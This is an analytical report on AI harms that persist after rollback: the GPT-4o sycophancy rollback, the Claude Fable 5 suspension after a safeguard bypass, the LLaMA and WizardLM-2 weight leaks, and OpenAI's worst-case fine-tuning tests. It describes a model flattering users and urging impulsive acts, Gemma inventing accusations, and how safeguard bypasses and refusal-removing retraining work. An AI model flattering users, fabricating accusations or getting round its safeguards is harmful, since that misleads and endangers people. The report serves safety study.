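# AI risks that rollback cannot reverse: released weights, extracted knowledge, distilled copies and imitation

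## What rollback can undo, and what it leaves behind

A large language model is a computer program that answers written requests with text, and many can now also write software or carry out research tasks. Most companies that develop these models run them on machines they control and let users send requests over the internet. This makes rollback possible, which means withdrawing a deployed model or restoring an earlier version after a fault is discovered. Software companies have long repaired faulty products this way, and AI developers now do the same.

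Some harm from a model, however, continues after the developer has withdrawn access to it. This is residual harm. For example, a person who has received dangerous instructions still has them after the service closes. The more residual harm a release can cause, the more important pre-release assurance becomes, meaning evidence and argument, completed before release, that the model's risk is acceptable.

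### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

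The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to get it later on 29 April.

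The fault came from training, in which OpenAI adjusts its models with reward signals, scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed memory and how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

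OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the launch, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, found that these users were also more likely to return daily. OpenAI had no pre-deployment test for sycophancy, but some people there thought the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. The company therefore had a warning before release, but it was a matter of judgement, and the test results favoured launching.

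Users prompted the correction by posting examples on social media over the weekend. In one, described by Fortune, GPT-4o encouraged a person who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The fault was easy to detect because anyone who opened the chatbot could see it. A criminal who obtains forbidden help has no reason to publicize it, so that kind of failure is harder to detect.

Restoring the old version fixed the default behaviour for every later conversation. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, pointed out that sycophancy acquired in training becomes part of the model, so a company cannot simply switch it off. But OpenAI still had the earlier model and could restore it in full.

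The rollback also restored the earlier model's faults. That version dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was among the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback also could not undo anything a user had already done with the chatbot's encouragement. The same investigation uncovered nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Those cases span a wider period, and it would be wrong to attribute them to five days in April, but they indicate the kind of harm that restoring a model does not repair.

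### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government forced Anthropic into a withdrawal it opposed. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. These included classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

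Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, raised concerns with senior officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) recounts, from several media reports, that Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards and obtained restricted information about cyberattacks. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence to supply either model to any place outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. The order was issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

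The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. According to Nolan, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

Anthropic and the administration both trace the Commerce Department's order to the discovery of a bypass, but otherwise disagree about what led to the order. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters (2026), which saw the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company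 had 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and complained that the letter gave no specifics.

It is harder to establish how much danger there was. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. In one instance Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these findings are right, the bypass gave an attacker little uplift, which is the increase in what a person can do with a model compared with without it. The marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from models and information already available, would then be small too. But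 Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result.

Whatever the size of the danger, the suspension ended all further use of the model, including by anyone else who had found the same bypass, because Anthropic had never given users a copy. Nolan cites a Semafor report that US officials suspected a group linked to China had already found the bypass, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. If they were right, the group lost its access on 12 June but kept whatever it had obtained by then.

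The suspension also gave Anthropic time to train a new classifier. By the company's own figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, about 18 days after imposing them, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

While the model was suspended, some of its answers were still circulating. *Claude Code traces preview*, a collection of Fable 5 session logs on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, describes its contents as what could be gathered "before it was taken away". Others then copied the collection. In *Glint Research*, CompactAI asked the owner of one byte-for-byte copy to delete it or credit the original, and mentioned several more copies. On 22 June, ten days into the suspension, a downloadable model appeared with Fable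 5 in its name. The hosting company's page, Featherless' *TeichAI/Gemma-4-31B-Fable-5-Agent-Distill* (2026), describes it as trained on logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and on community chat data. The sessions visible in the preview are ordinary programming work, and the existence of a derived model doesn't prove that it performs well. But about three days of public access were enough to put some of Fable 5's outputs beyond Anthropic's control.

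### Why control of access matters

What Anthropic could stop depended on who held the model's weights. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The derived model that Featherless lists has 31 billion of them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. With hosted access, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and users see only the answers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and each download creates a complete working copy that needs no further contact with the developer.

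Anyone who holds a model's weights can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further to change its behaviour, including any refusals the developer trained into it. The classifiers that a developer runs around its own service do not come with the weights. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, does not require the original's weights, so hosted models are open to it too.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams, three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew up a plan for faults that emerge after release. A deployment correction, in their sense, is any restriction that a developer places on a model after deployment, from banning a user to shutting the model down. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, distinguish five kinds:

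- User-based restrictions block particular people or groups, or reserve access for an approved list.
- Access frequency limits cap the number of requests, users or applications.
- Capability or feature restrictions filter the model's outputs, shorten the text it can take into account, or prevent customers from fine-tuning it.
- Use case restrictions prohibit high-stakes applications, for example, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser.
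- Shutdown ranges from removing a model from the market to destroying it.

Developers can combine these measures, and the Fable 5 affair involved several. The government ordered a user-based restriction, which became a shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. O'Brien and colleagues had already noted that such restrictions require a means of identifying people. Mythos 5 then returned for an approved list of US organisations, and Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter. The GPT-4o rollback was a market removal of one version. For market removals, O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may also need to pull earlier versions if it is unclear whether reverting to them would solve the problem, as it was with OpenAI's late-March version.

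Shutting down a model becomes more disruptive as more people rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues cite two early withdrawals, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days, both too soon for many businesses to have built on them. They worried that companies would hesitate longer over models that more users depend on. There was some evidence of this in 2026, when Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow finding. The objection may have been sound, but the same reasoning would also delay the withdrawal of a model with a serious fault.

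The paper's scheme covers models that a developer offers through an interface it controls, and the paper considers the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. All five kinds of restriction act on something the developer operates: an account, a counter, a filter, a contract or a server. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer uses none of these, and copies of Meta's LLaMA and Microsoft's WizardLM-2 stayed in circulation after attempts to withdraw them. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on another company's hosted model. The company with the hosted model is the one that shuts down, because nobody can recall the leaked model.

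### A simple account of total harm

A short formula separates the harm that withdrawal can limit from the harm that it cannot:

H = rT + R

Here H is the total harm from a release, r is the rate of harm while people have access, T is the time from release until withdrawal, and R is the residual harm. The formula treats r as constant, but the real rate changes with the number of users and what they learn to do. Both r and R should count only marginal harm. If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass of Fable 5 would add very little to either.

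T includes the time to notice a fault, decide what to do and act. For GPT-4o, T was about five days, including one for the replacement. For Fable 5, it was a little over three days, though the switch-off took only an evening after the order arrived.

Suppose a faulty model causes 10 arbitrary units of harm a day, and better monitoring cuts the time to withdrawal from 10 days to 2. How much the monitoring helps depends on R, and the table gives three possibilities for R.

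| What remains after withdrawal | H when T = 10 days | H when T = 2 days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (R = 0) | 100 + 0 = 100 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 80% |
| Outputs that others collect, adding 25 units of residual harm a day (R = 25T) | 100 + 250 = 350 | 20 + 50 = 70 | 80% |
| Weights that others download on the first day (R = 500) | 100 + 500 = 600 | 20 + 500 = 520 | 13% |

Faster detection always cuts rT, in this example from 100 units to 20. It also cuts the residual harm R when R grows with T, as it does when somebody collects a hosted model's answers day by day. Monitoring such a model is therefore worth more than it would seem from the visible harm alone. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 partly so that it could investigate bypasses and stop successful attacks quickly.

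With published weights, R may be complete at the moment of release. The harm can come months later, but the developer has already lost the power to prevent it, and even an instant withdrawal would leave 500 units in the example. The same can happen with a hosted model if a single answer is dangerous enough. R then rises sharply on the day somebody receives that answer, and detection a day later does not undo it.

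The balance between rT and R affects how cautious a developer has to be before each release. OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and releasing updates that often is easier to defend when a bad one results in a few days of rT. Staged release, which opens access in steps with a chance to stop between them, lowers r while the developer is still learning, and it lowers R to the extent that fewer people can collect anything. It doesn't offer this protection once a step consists of publishing the weights, and the old argument for waiting before an irreversible act then applies.

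Harm can continue after a rollback in four ways. People who downloaded the model's weights can keep running and altering it. People who obtained hazardous help from the model can keep using what they learned. Developers who collected its outputs can train other models on them. Once the model has demonstrated that a capability is possible, rivals know that the capability is worth pursuing, even if they never had access to the model.

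## LLaMA and WizardLM-2: withdrawn weights that stayed in circulation

Meta and Microsoft have each lost control of a model's weights and then tried to withdraw them. Meta meant to share LLaMA only with approved researchers, but within days of the launch in 2023 anyone could download it. Microsoft's researchers published WizardLM-2 in 2024 before the company had finished its checks, and deleted it a few hours later.

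### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for access and accept a noncommercial licence, which Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta had withdrawn its Galactica model three months earlier. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attributed the restrictions on LLaMA to the abuse that Galactica had attracted, as Goldman (2024) recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*.

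Meta sent LLaMA's weights to approved researchers. On Friday 3 March, somebody posted on the forum 4chan a link to the files, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, a file-sharing method in which people downloading a file also pass pieces of it to one another. Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it, according to *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The company replied that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of releasing models.

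Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, inferred that the leak came from somebody Meta had approved and not from an employee. He told his followers about a fast source for the files, and Meta closed it within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes setting up a replacement with another hosting company. By his count, more than 140,000 people saw his announcement, and he assumed that thousands downloaded the model.

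Meta also sent takedown requests to the sites where people were sharing LLaMA. Hugging Face received requests on 6 March and complied. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, a Hugging Face staff member, invited Meta and an uploader to discuss a request in public. On 20 March a contractor sent GitHub, a site for sharing software, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), a copyright complaint about one of Presser's projects. GitHub took down the project and every copy that other users had made of it, 403 in all. The project contained a script for downloading LLaMA, not the weights, so the takedown removed a convenient way to get the files but left the files where they were.

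By then developers were already building on LLaMA. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running such models on one's own computer. Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA into a chatbot, Alpaca, and in April Microsoft and Peking University used the same base for the first WizardLM, according to OSAI Index's *WizardLM*. On 19 April Willison (2023), in *LLaVA*, described a model that could also interpret images. Its developers had built it on Vicuna, itself a derivative of LLaMA, so less than seven weeks after the leak, LLaMA's derivatives had derivatives of their own. Some of these teams may have had Meta's approval, so not all their work can be credited to the leak. But each new model was another set of weights that a full recall would have had to include.

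In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread and had done little to stop the model from assisting with crime (Senator Hawley's office, 2023). For example, LLaMA wrote a note in which someone poses as a person's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators documented only modest misuse, in which people used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Goldman also cites a Reuters report from November 2024 that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. That version may not have come from the leak, because Meta had openly published the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023.

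The leak contributed to that decision. LeCun told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders, and that people wrote in urging the company to open it up. Meta therefore had less reason to keep chasing copies of the original, and the weights were still easy to find three years after it tried to remove them. In February 2025 the smallest LLaMA was still on Hugging Face, where huggyllama's *llama-7b* recorded 193,615 downloads in a month. A copy of the page from June 2026 shows another 189,033. One program can download the same files many times, so far fewer people may have downloaded them. The uploader asks that only those with Meta's approval use the copy.

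### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2

Microsoft's researchers announced WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and put its weights online for anyone to download. The researchers belonged to Microsoft Research Asia, according to Android Authority, and had skipped a required step. An employee told The Information that Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, after testing whether it could do harmful things such as producing violent or disturbing content. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes The Information's report.

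The researchers deleted the model within hours. On 16 April they apologized on X, saying they had "accidentally missed" the toxicity test because they had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process well. They said they were completing the test quickly, and teiss reported that they promised to finish it before releasing the model again.

According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people downloaded WizardLM-2 before Microsoft removed it from GitHub and Hugging Face, and uploaded it again to the same two sites. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

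At least one company, OctoAI, was also offering the model commercially. It had added WizardLM-2 to its service for running open models at almost the moment Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available, labelled it experimental, and published the results of its own toxicity test that week. The company had a commercial interest in the result, and its test did not replace the one Microsoft required. Microsoft does not appear to have ever published the results of its own test.

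### Leaks and mistaken publication

Meta's security depended on every approved researcher keeping the LLaMA weights private, and the senators asked how many researchers there were and how Meta had vetted them. The number matters because one leak is enough for the weights to spread. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Better vetting lowers each person's risk, but a leak can still be likely if many people have the weights.

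The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA on machines that Meta controlled. That would have reduced the risk of a leak by keeping the weights out of researchers' hands. But the senators accepted that having the full model allows research that is harder to do with a closed one, so the restriction would have hindered some of the work LLaMA was meant to support.

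The mistaken publication of WizardLM-2 was a failure of Microsoft's release procedure. Microsoft required approval, but its researchers were able to publish the weights without it. A technical block on uploading weights before the board approves the release would deal with that problem directly. Stronger security would not have kept the model private, because nobody broke into Microsoft or betrayed its trust.

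Releasing models less often can leave more time for testing, but the researchers blamed the long gap between releases for their unfamiliarity with the process. Although this is only one team's account of its own mistake, it suggests that infrequent releases offer little protection unless something enforces the checks.

When copies of WizardLM-2 spread, Microsoft didn't know whether the model would pass the test. It might well have passed, in which case the copies did no harm that the test would have prevented. But if a test the next day had found a fault, Microsoft could no longer have corrected it in those copies. Developers therefore have to test weights before publishing them, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in 2025.

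### Why recall fails

An owner who returns a recalled car can no longer drive it, but weights are files, and every copy works as well as the original. After Microsoft deleted its WizardLM-2 files, people who had downloaded them could still use them and share more copies. A recall therefore has to reach every copy, because any that remains can be used to make more.

No single party can remove every copy of a model. GitHub can remove files from GitHub, but Meta had to approach Hugging Face separately, and neither company controls the other sites where people might upload a model. A torrent is even harder to shut down because the people sharing the files also host them. Other copies sit on private computers where no one is likely to find them. A government can order a developer to recall a model, as EU law allows, but the order does not help the developer find the copies.

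Local copies run without any contact with the developer, so the developer can neither switch them off nor repair them. The senators similarly argued that companies can update and control centralized models more effectively. Meta can train a safer successor, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep using it.

People also modify their copies. A website can look for a known file by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing even one weight produces a different code. Ordinary users routinely change weights when they fine-tune a model or compress it to fit a smaller computer. Hugging Face also listed 590 adapters for huggyllama's copy of LLaMA. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour when loaded alongside it, and they need not contain any of Meta's weights.

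Searching by name is unreliable too. OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral model on which Microsoft's researchers had built it. OctoAI said it used this name because it planned to keep replacing the model with better variants, but anyone searching the service for "WizardLM" could have missed it.

### Gemma and the value of friction

Google withdrew only the most convenient form of access to its model Gemma when it removed it from AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained in a letter that Gemma invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) reports that she published the letter on Friday 31 October 2025 and that Google announced the removal later that day.

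Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, Android Authority reported in *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Gemma is also an open-weight family, so the removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded. On 21 November, Senator Marsha Blackburn accused Google of failing to respond meaningfully, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

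Google said it had never intended Gemma for consumers with factual questions. If so, the removal was a reasonable partial remedy. People who casually ask a chatbot about a politician are unlikely to download and run a model themselves, so closing the website prevents many of the conversations that would produce such a falsehood. It does much less to stop someone who already has the weights and wants to produce false accusations.

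Takedowns can make a model harder to find and slower to obtain. Presser's torrent download of LLaMA would have taken more than 16 hours, while a faster source had him using the model in about 30 minutes. Takedowns can also deprive people of commercial hosting, which matters most for large models. Presser estimated in 2023 that the largest LLaMA needed a specialized processor that cost about $2 an hour to rent. Hosting companies may well comply with a complaint because they have customers and a reputation to protect. But a developer has to keep complaining, and Featherless still has a page for the smallest LLaMA.

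Legal risk is a further deterrent. Meta's notice asked GitHub to act against the account holder as well as remove the files, and businesses had to consider LLaMA's noncommercial licence. This seems to have had some effect, since LeCun described companies that could have downloaded the leaked model asking Meta for a lawful version instead. A developer that publishes weights by mistake may be in a weaker position, because it may already have given people permission to share them. GitHub advises copyright owners to check whether their own licences authorize a copy before they send a notice.

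But making the weights harder to get deters law-abiding people most. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Stanford's researchers held back Alpaca's weights while they consulted Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, whereas others used the leaked files.

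Meserole's objection is strong, but it matters less for some harms than for others. Suppose that 1,000 people have a withdrawn model and would together cause the 500 units of residual harm in the earlier example, but 900 give up because of the friction. If everyone would have caused equal harm, 50 units remain. But if one determined person accounts for 400 units and keeps using the model, and the other 100 units are spread evenly among the rest, about 410 remain.

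Friction therefore helps against spam, harassment and casual falsehoods, where the damage depends largely on how many people take part. It offers little protection if a model could help one capable person cause a catastrophe, because that person has the strongest reason to keep a copy.

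## gpt-oss: testing and hardening weights before they are published

OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models before it published them, which Microsoft's researchers had failed to do with WizardLM-2. It also postponed the launch for more safety tests, and on 11 July 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company did not yet know how long they would take. Gizmodo quotes him as giving the reason that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), wrote that "this one can't be deprecated".

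OpenAI released the two models on 5 August. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, described them as the company's first open release since GPT-2. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and runs on a single high-end processor, while the smaller one needs only 16 GB of memory. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain the models to cause harm.

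### Testing the model an attacker could make

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of its tests, recommends a method it calls malicious fine-tuning. Before publishing a model's weights, the developer trains away the model's refusals, trains it to be as good as possible at the dangerous task, and assesses the most dangerous version it can produce. Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. The paper objects that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker can train to stop refusing and to be better at the dangerous task.

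The result depends on how capable an attacker the developer assumes. Wallace and colleagues assumed one with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, since even the minimum is about an eighth of the cost of training gpt-oss-120b (2.1 million processor-hours, or about $8.4 million at an assumed $4 an hour). OpenAI also used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match in 2025.

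Retraining easily removed the refusals, leaving a model that refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as before on general tests. OpenAI therefore did not count the refusals as a safeguard in the rest of its assessment and looked only at what the model could do.

OpenAI measured this against its Preparedness Framework, its written scheme for dangerous capabilities. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI used o3, one of its hosted models, as a reference point because it had judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

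In the biology tests, models had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, show practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, and give long answers about biological threats. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. In the cyber tests, models solved security puzzles from hacking competitions and tried to break into simulated computer networks.

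| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Retrained gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on practical knowledge, worse on the other three | Generally the strongest, with a clear lead on one test |
| Four biology tests with SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
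| Security puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

Retraining substantially improved performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It surpassed the approximate expert score on the long-answer test but still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had created training data to address that weakness.

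Retraining the model on 264 cybersecurity puzzles hardly improved its performance. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone who wants to attack a live system unnoticed, but it would matter less to a well-funded group searching published software for flaws on its own machines.

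OpenAI's decision rested on whether attackers could raise gpt-oss-120b to High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers could not reach High capability in either area. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance open-weight capability in biology, because on most of the biology tests some existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say that these findings contributed to the release, but they describe the final judgement of risk as "a holistic process", so no formula would have blocked the model automatically.

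### What the outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, although METR counted eight. The review improved the tests. For example, OpenAI added training data that more closely resembled the laboratory-procedure test, and it reran a corrected version of that test after finding that the earlier one had overestimated performance.

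METR had reason to press for this because the earlier o3 model had already beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests, with the laboratory-procedure test the only exception. Much of the case for rating o3 below High therefore seemed to depend on that one result. OpenAI later got a second such result from a new troubleshooting test, on which o3 also scored below the experts.

But METR could not establish how close either model was to the High threshold. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not reveal them. Readers can see that gpt-oss generally scored no higher than o3, which OpenAI placed below High. The models' margin below High may have been small, given that OpenAI had treated another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025.

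The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication and had METR remove one reference to a confidential draft. METR says this did not change its conclusions. Even so, gpt-oss received more outside scrutiny of its worst case than most open-weight models, and the reviewers had time to change the experiments. A year later, outside evaluators tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 only days before its weights were due to be published.

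### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, which Wallace and colleagues say they considered more important than in previous releases because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards.

There is a good argument for judging a release this way. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding gpt-oss protects nobody from them and deprives legitimate users of a useful tool. The residual harm R in the earlier formula would then be close to zero, even though nobody could withdraw the weights. The comparison was also cautious in one respect. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible but left the rival models unchanged, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

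Test scores do not fully measure what a release adds. Wallace and colleagues concede that models may also differ in how easily people can run or retrain them. A model that runs on a single processor carries a different risk from one with the same score that needs a rack of expensive machines.

A more serious problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on some scale of dangerous capability, a model scoring 80 would give a novice serious help with a weapon, and developers consider a gain of 3 points insignificant. The first new model scores 63, the second is compared with the first and scores 66, and the seventh scores 81. All seven pass the marginal-risk test, so open-weight models come to exceed 80 without anyone deciding that they should.

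Wallace and colleagues recognize the problem and therefore advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, are more critical. They call OpenAI's approach a "moving target", tied to the company's internal framework and without external oversight. They also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Their claim about oversight is a little too strong, because METR and SecureBio examined parts of the work, although neither could have stopped the release.

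OpenAI can reply that it also applied an absolute limit. If High capability corresponds to 80 in the example, its first question would block the seventh model however small the latest gain was. This is a good answer as long as the limit stays fixed, which is hard to verify while the thresholds are secret. METR suggested that developers publish their thresholds and avoid revising them for each new model, or at least share any changes before an evaluation that uses them. A limit also restrains only the developers who adopt it, for instance in written release commitments.

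Another reply is that restraint by one company achieves little if a rival will publish a similar model anyway. That may well be true when the rival's model is almost ready. But the rival may be months behind, and holding back would give people those months to prepare defences. The reply also becomes circular if every developer uses it, because each would be justifying its release by the releases it expects from the others.

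One way to keep the useful part of the marginal-risk test is to add a comparison with a baseline from a fixed date. In the example, the seventh model is 3 points above the previous one and 21 points above the original baseline. The 3-point increase is the better guide to what withholding that one model would achieve. The 21-point increase shows developers and governments how much the whole series has changed and gives them a reason to stop before the total becomes dangerous.

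People began altering gpt-oss soon after its release. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed have appeared. Casper said in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that a search of Hugging Face turned up about 7,000 such models from all developers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the original gpt-oss-120b was downloaded over 3 million times a month.

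The altered versions show that OpenAI was realistic to assume people would make them, and that refusals would not have been a lasting safeguard. Because OpenAI's assessment already allowed for such versions, they do not show that it was wrong. If OpenAI was right about the capabilities of gpt-oss, removing its refusals adds little catastrophic risk. Removing them can still make fraud or harassment easier, which the worst-case tests did not measure.

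### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers can use worst-case testing to learn whether a model is too dangerous to publish. Making the weights safe in a way that survives retraining would be better still. Most attempts before 2025 adjusted a finished model so that it refused harmful requests or appeared to have forgotten a subject. These adjustments tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it, and a little further training brings it back. Casper said the best methods of this kind usually withstood a few dozen steps of hostile retraining and at most a couple of hundred, where a step is one round of changes to the weights.

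In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning about hazardous biology. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, removed documents on the subject from the training data. They then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on either the filtered or the unfiltered data.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats, and about 92% of the documents passed without further review. A small classifier then screened the rest to select which ones to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the total, which inevitably included a lot of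 harmless biology.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The questions were harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge, so the experiment did not measure whether anyone could build a weapon.

They then retrained the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), more than ten times as much as the best adjustments to finished models had withstood. When the researchers instead trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the adjustments to finished models quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the hazardous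 knowledge. This matters because many people who fine-tune a model don't want to remove its safeguards but may do so by accident.

Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. Filtered models given a passage that contained the answer did about as well as unfiltered ones, because they could still read and reason about facts they had not learned in training. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts the model's handling of hazardous material helped, but no combination withstood retraining and information supplied in the prompt at the same time.

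How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue that if someone can find the dangerous text with a search tool, the model adds limited uplift, since they could have read the text directly. This is persuasive when the attacker needs a single fact, but less so when a novice has the right papers and can't understand them, because they may need a model to explain and combine them.

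### What it costs to restore the knowledge

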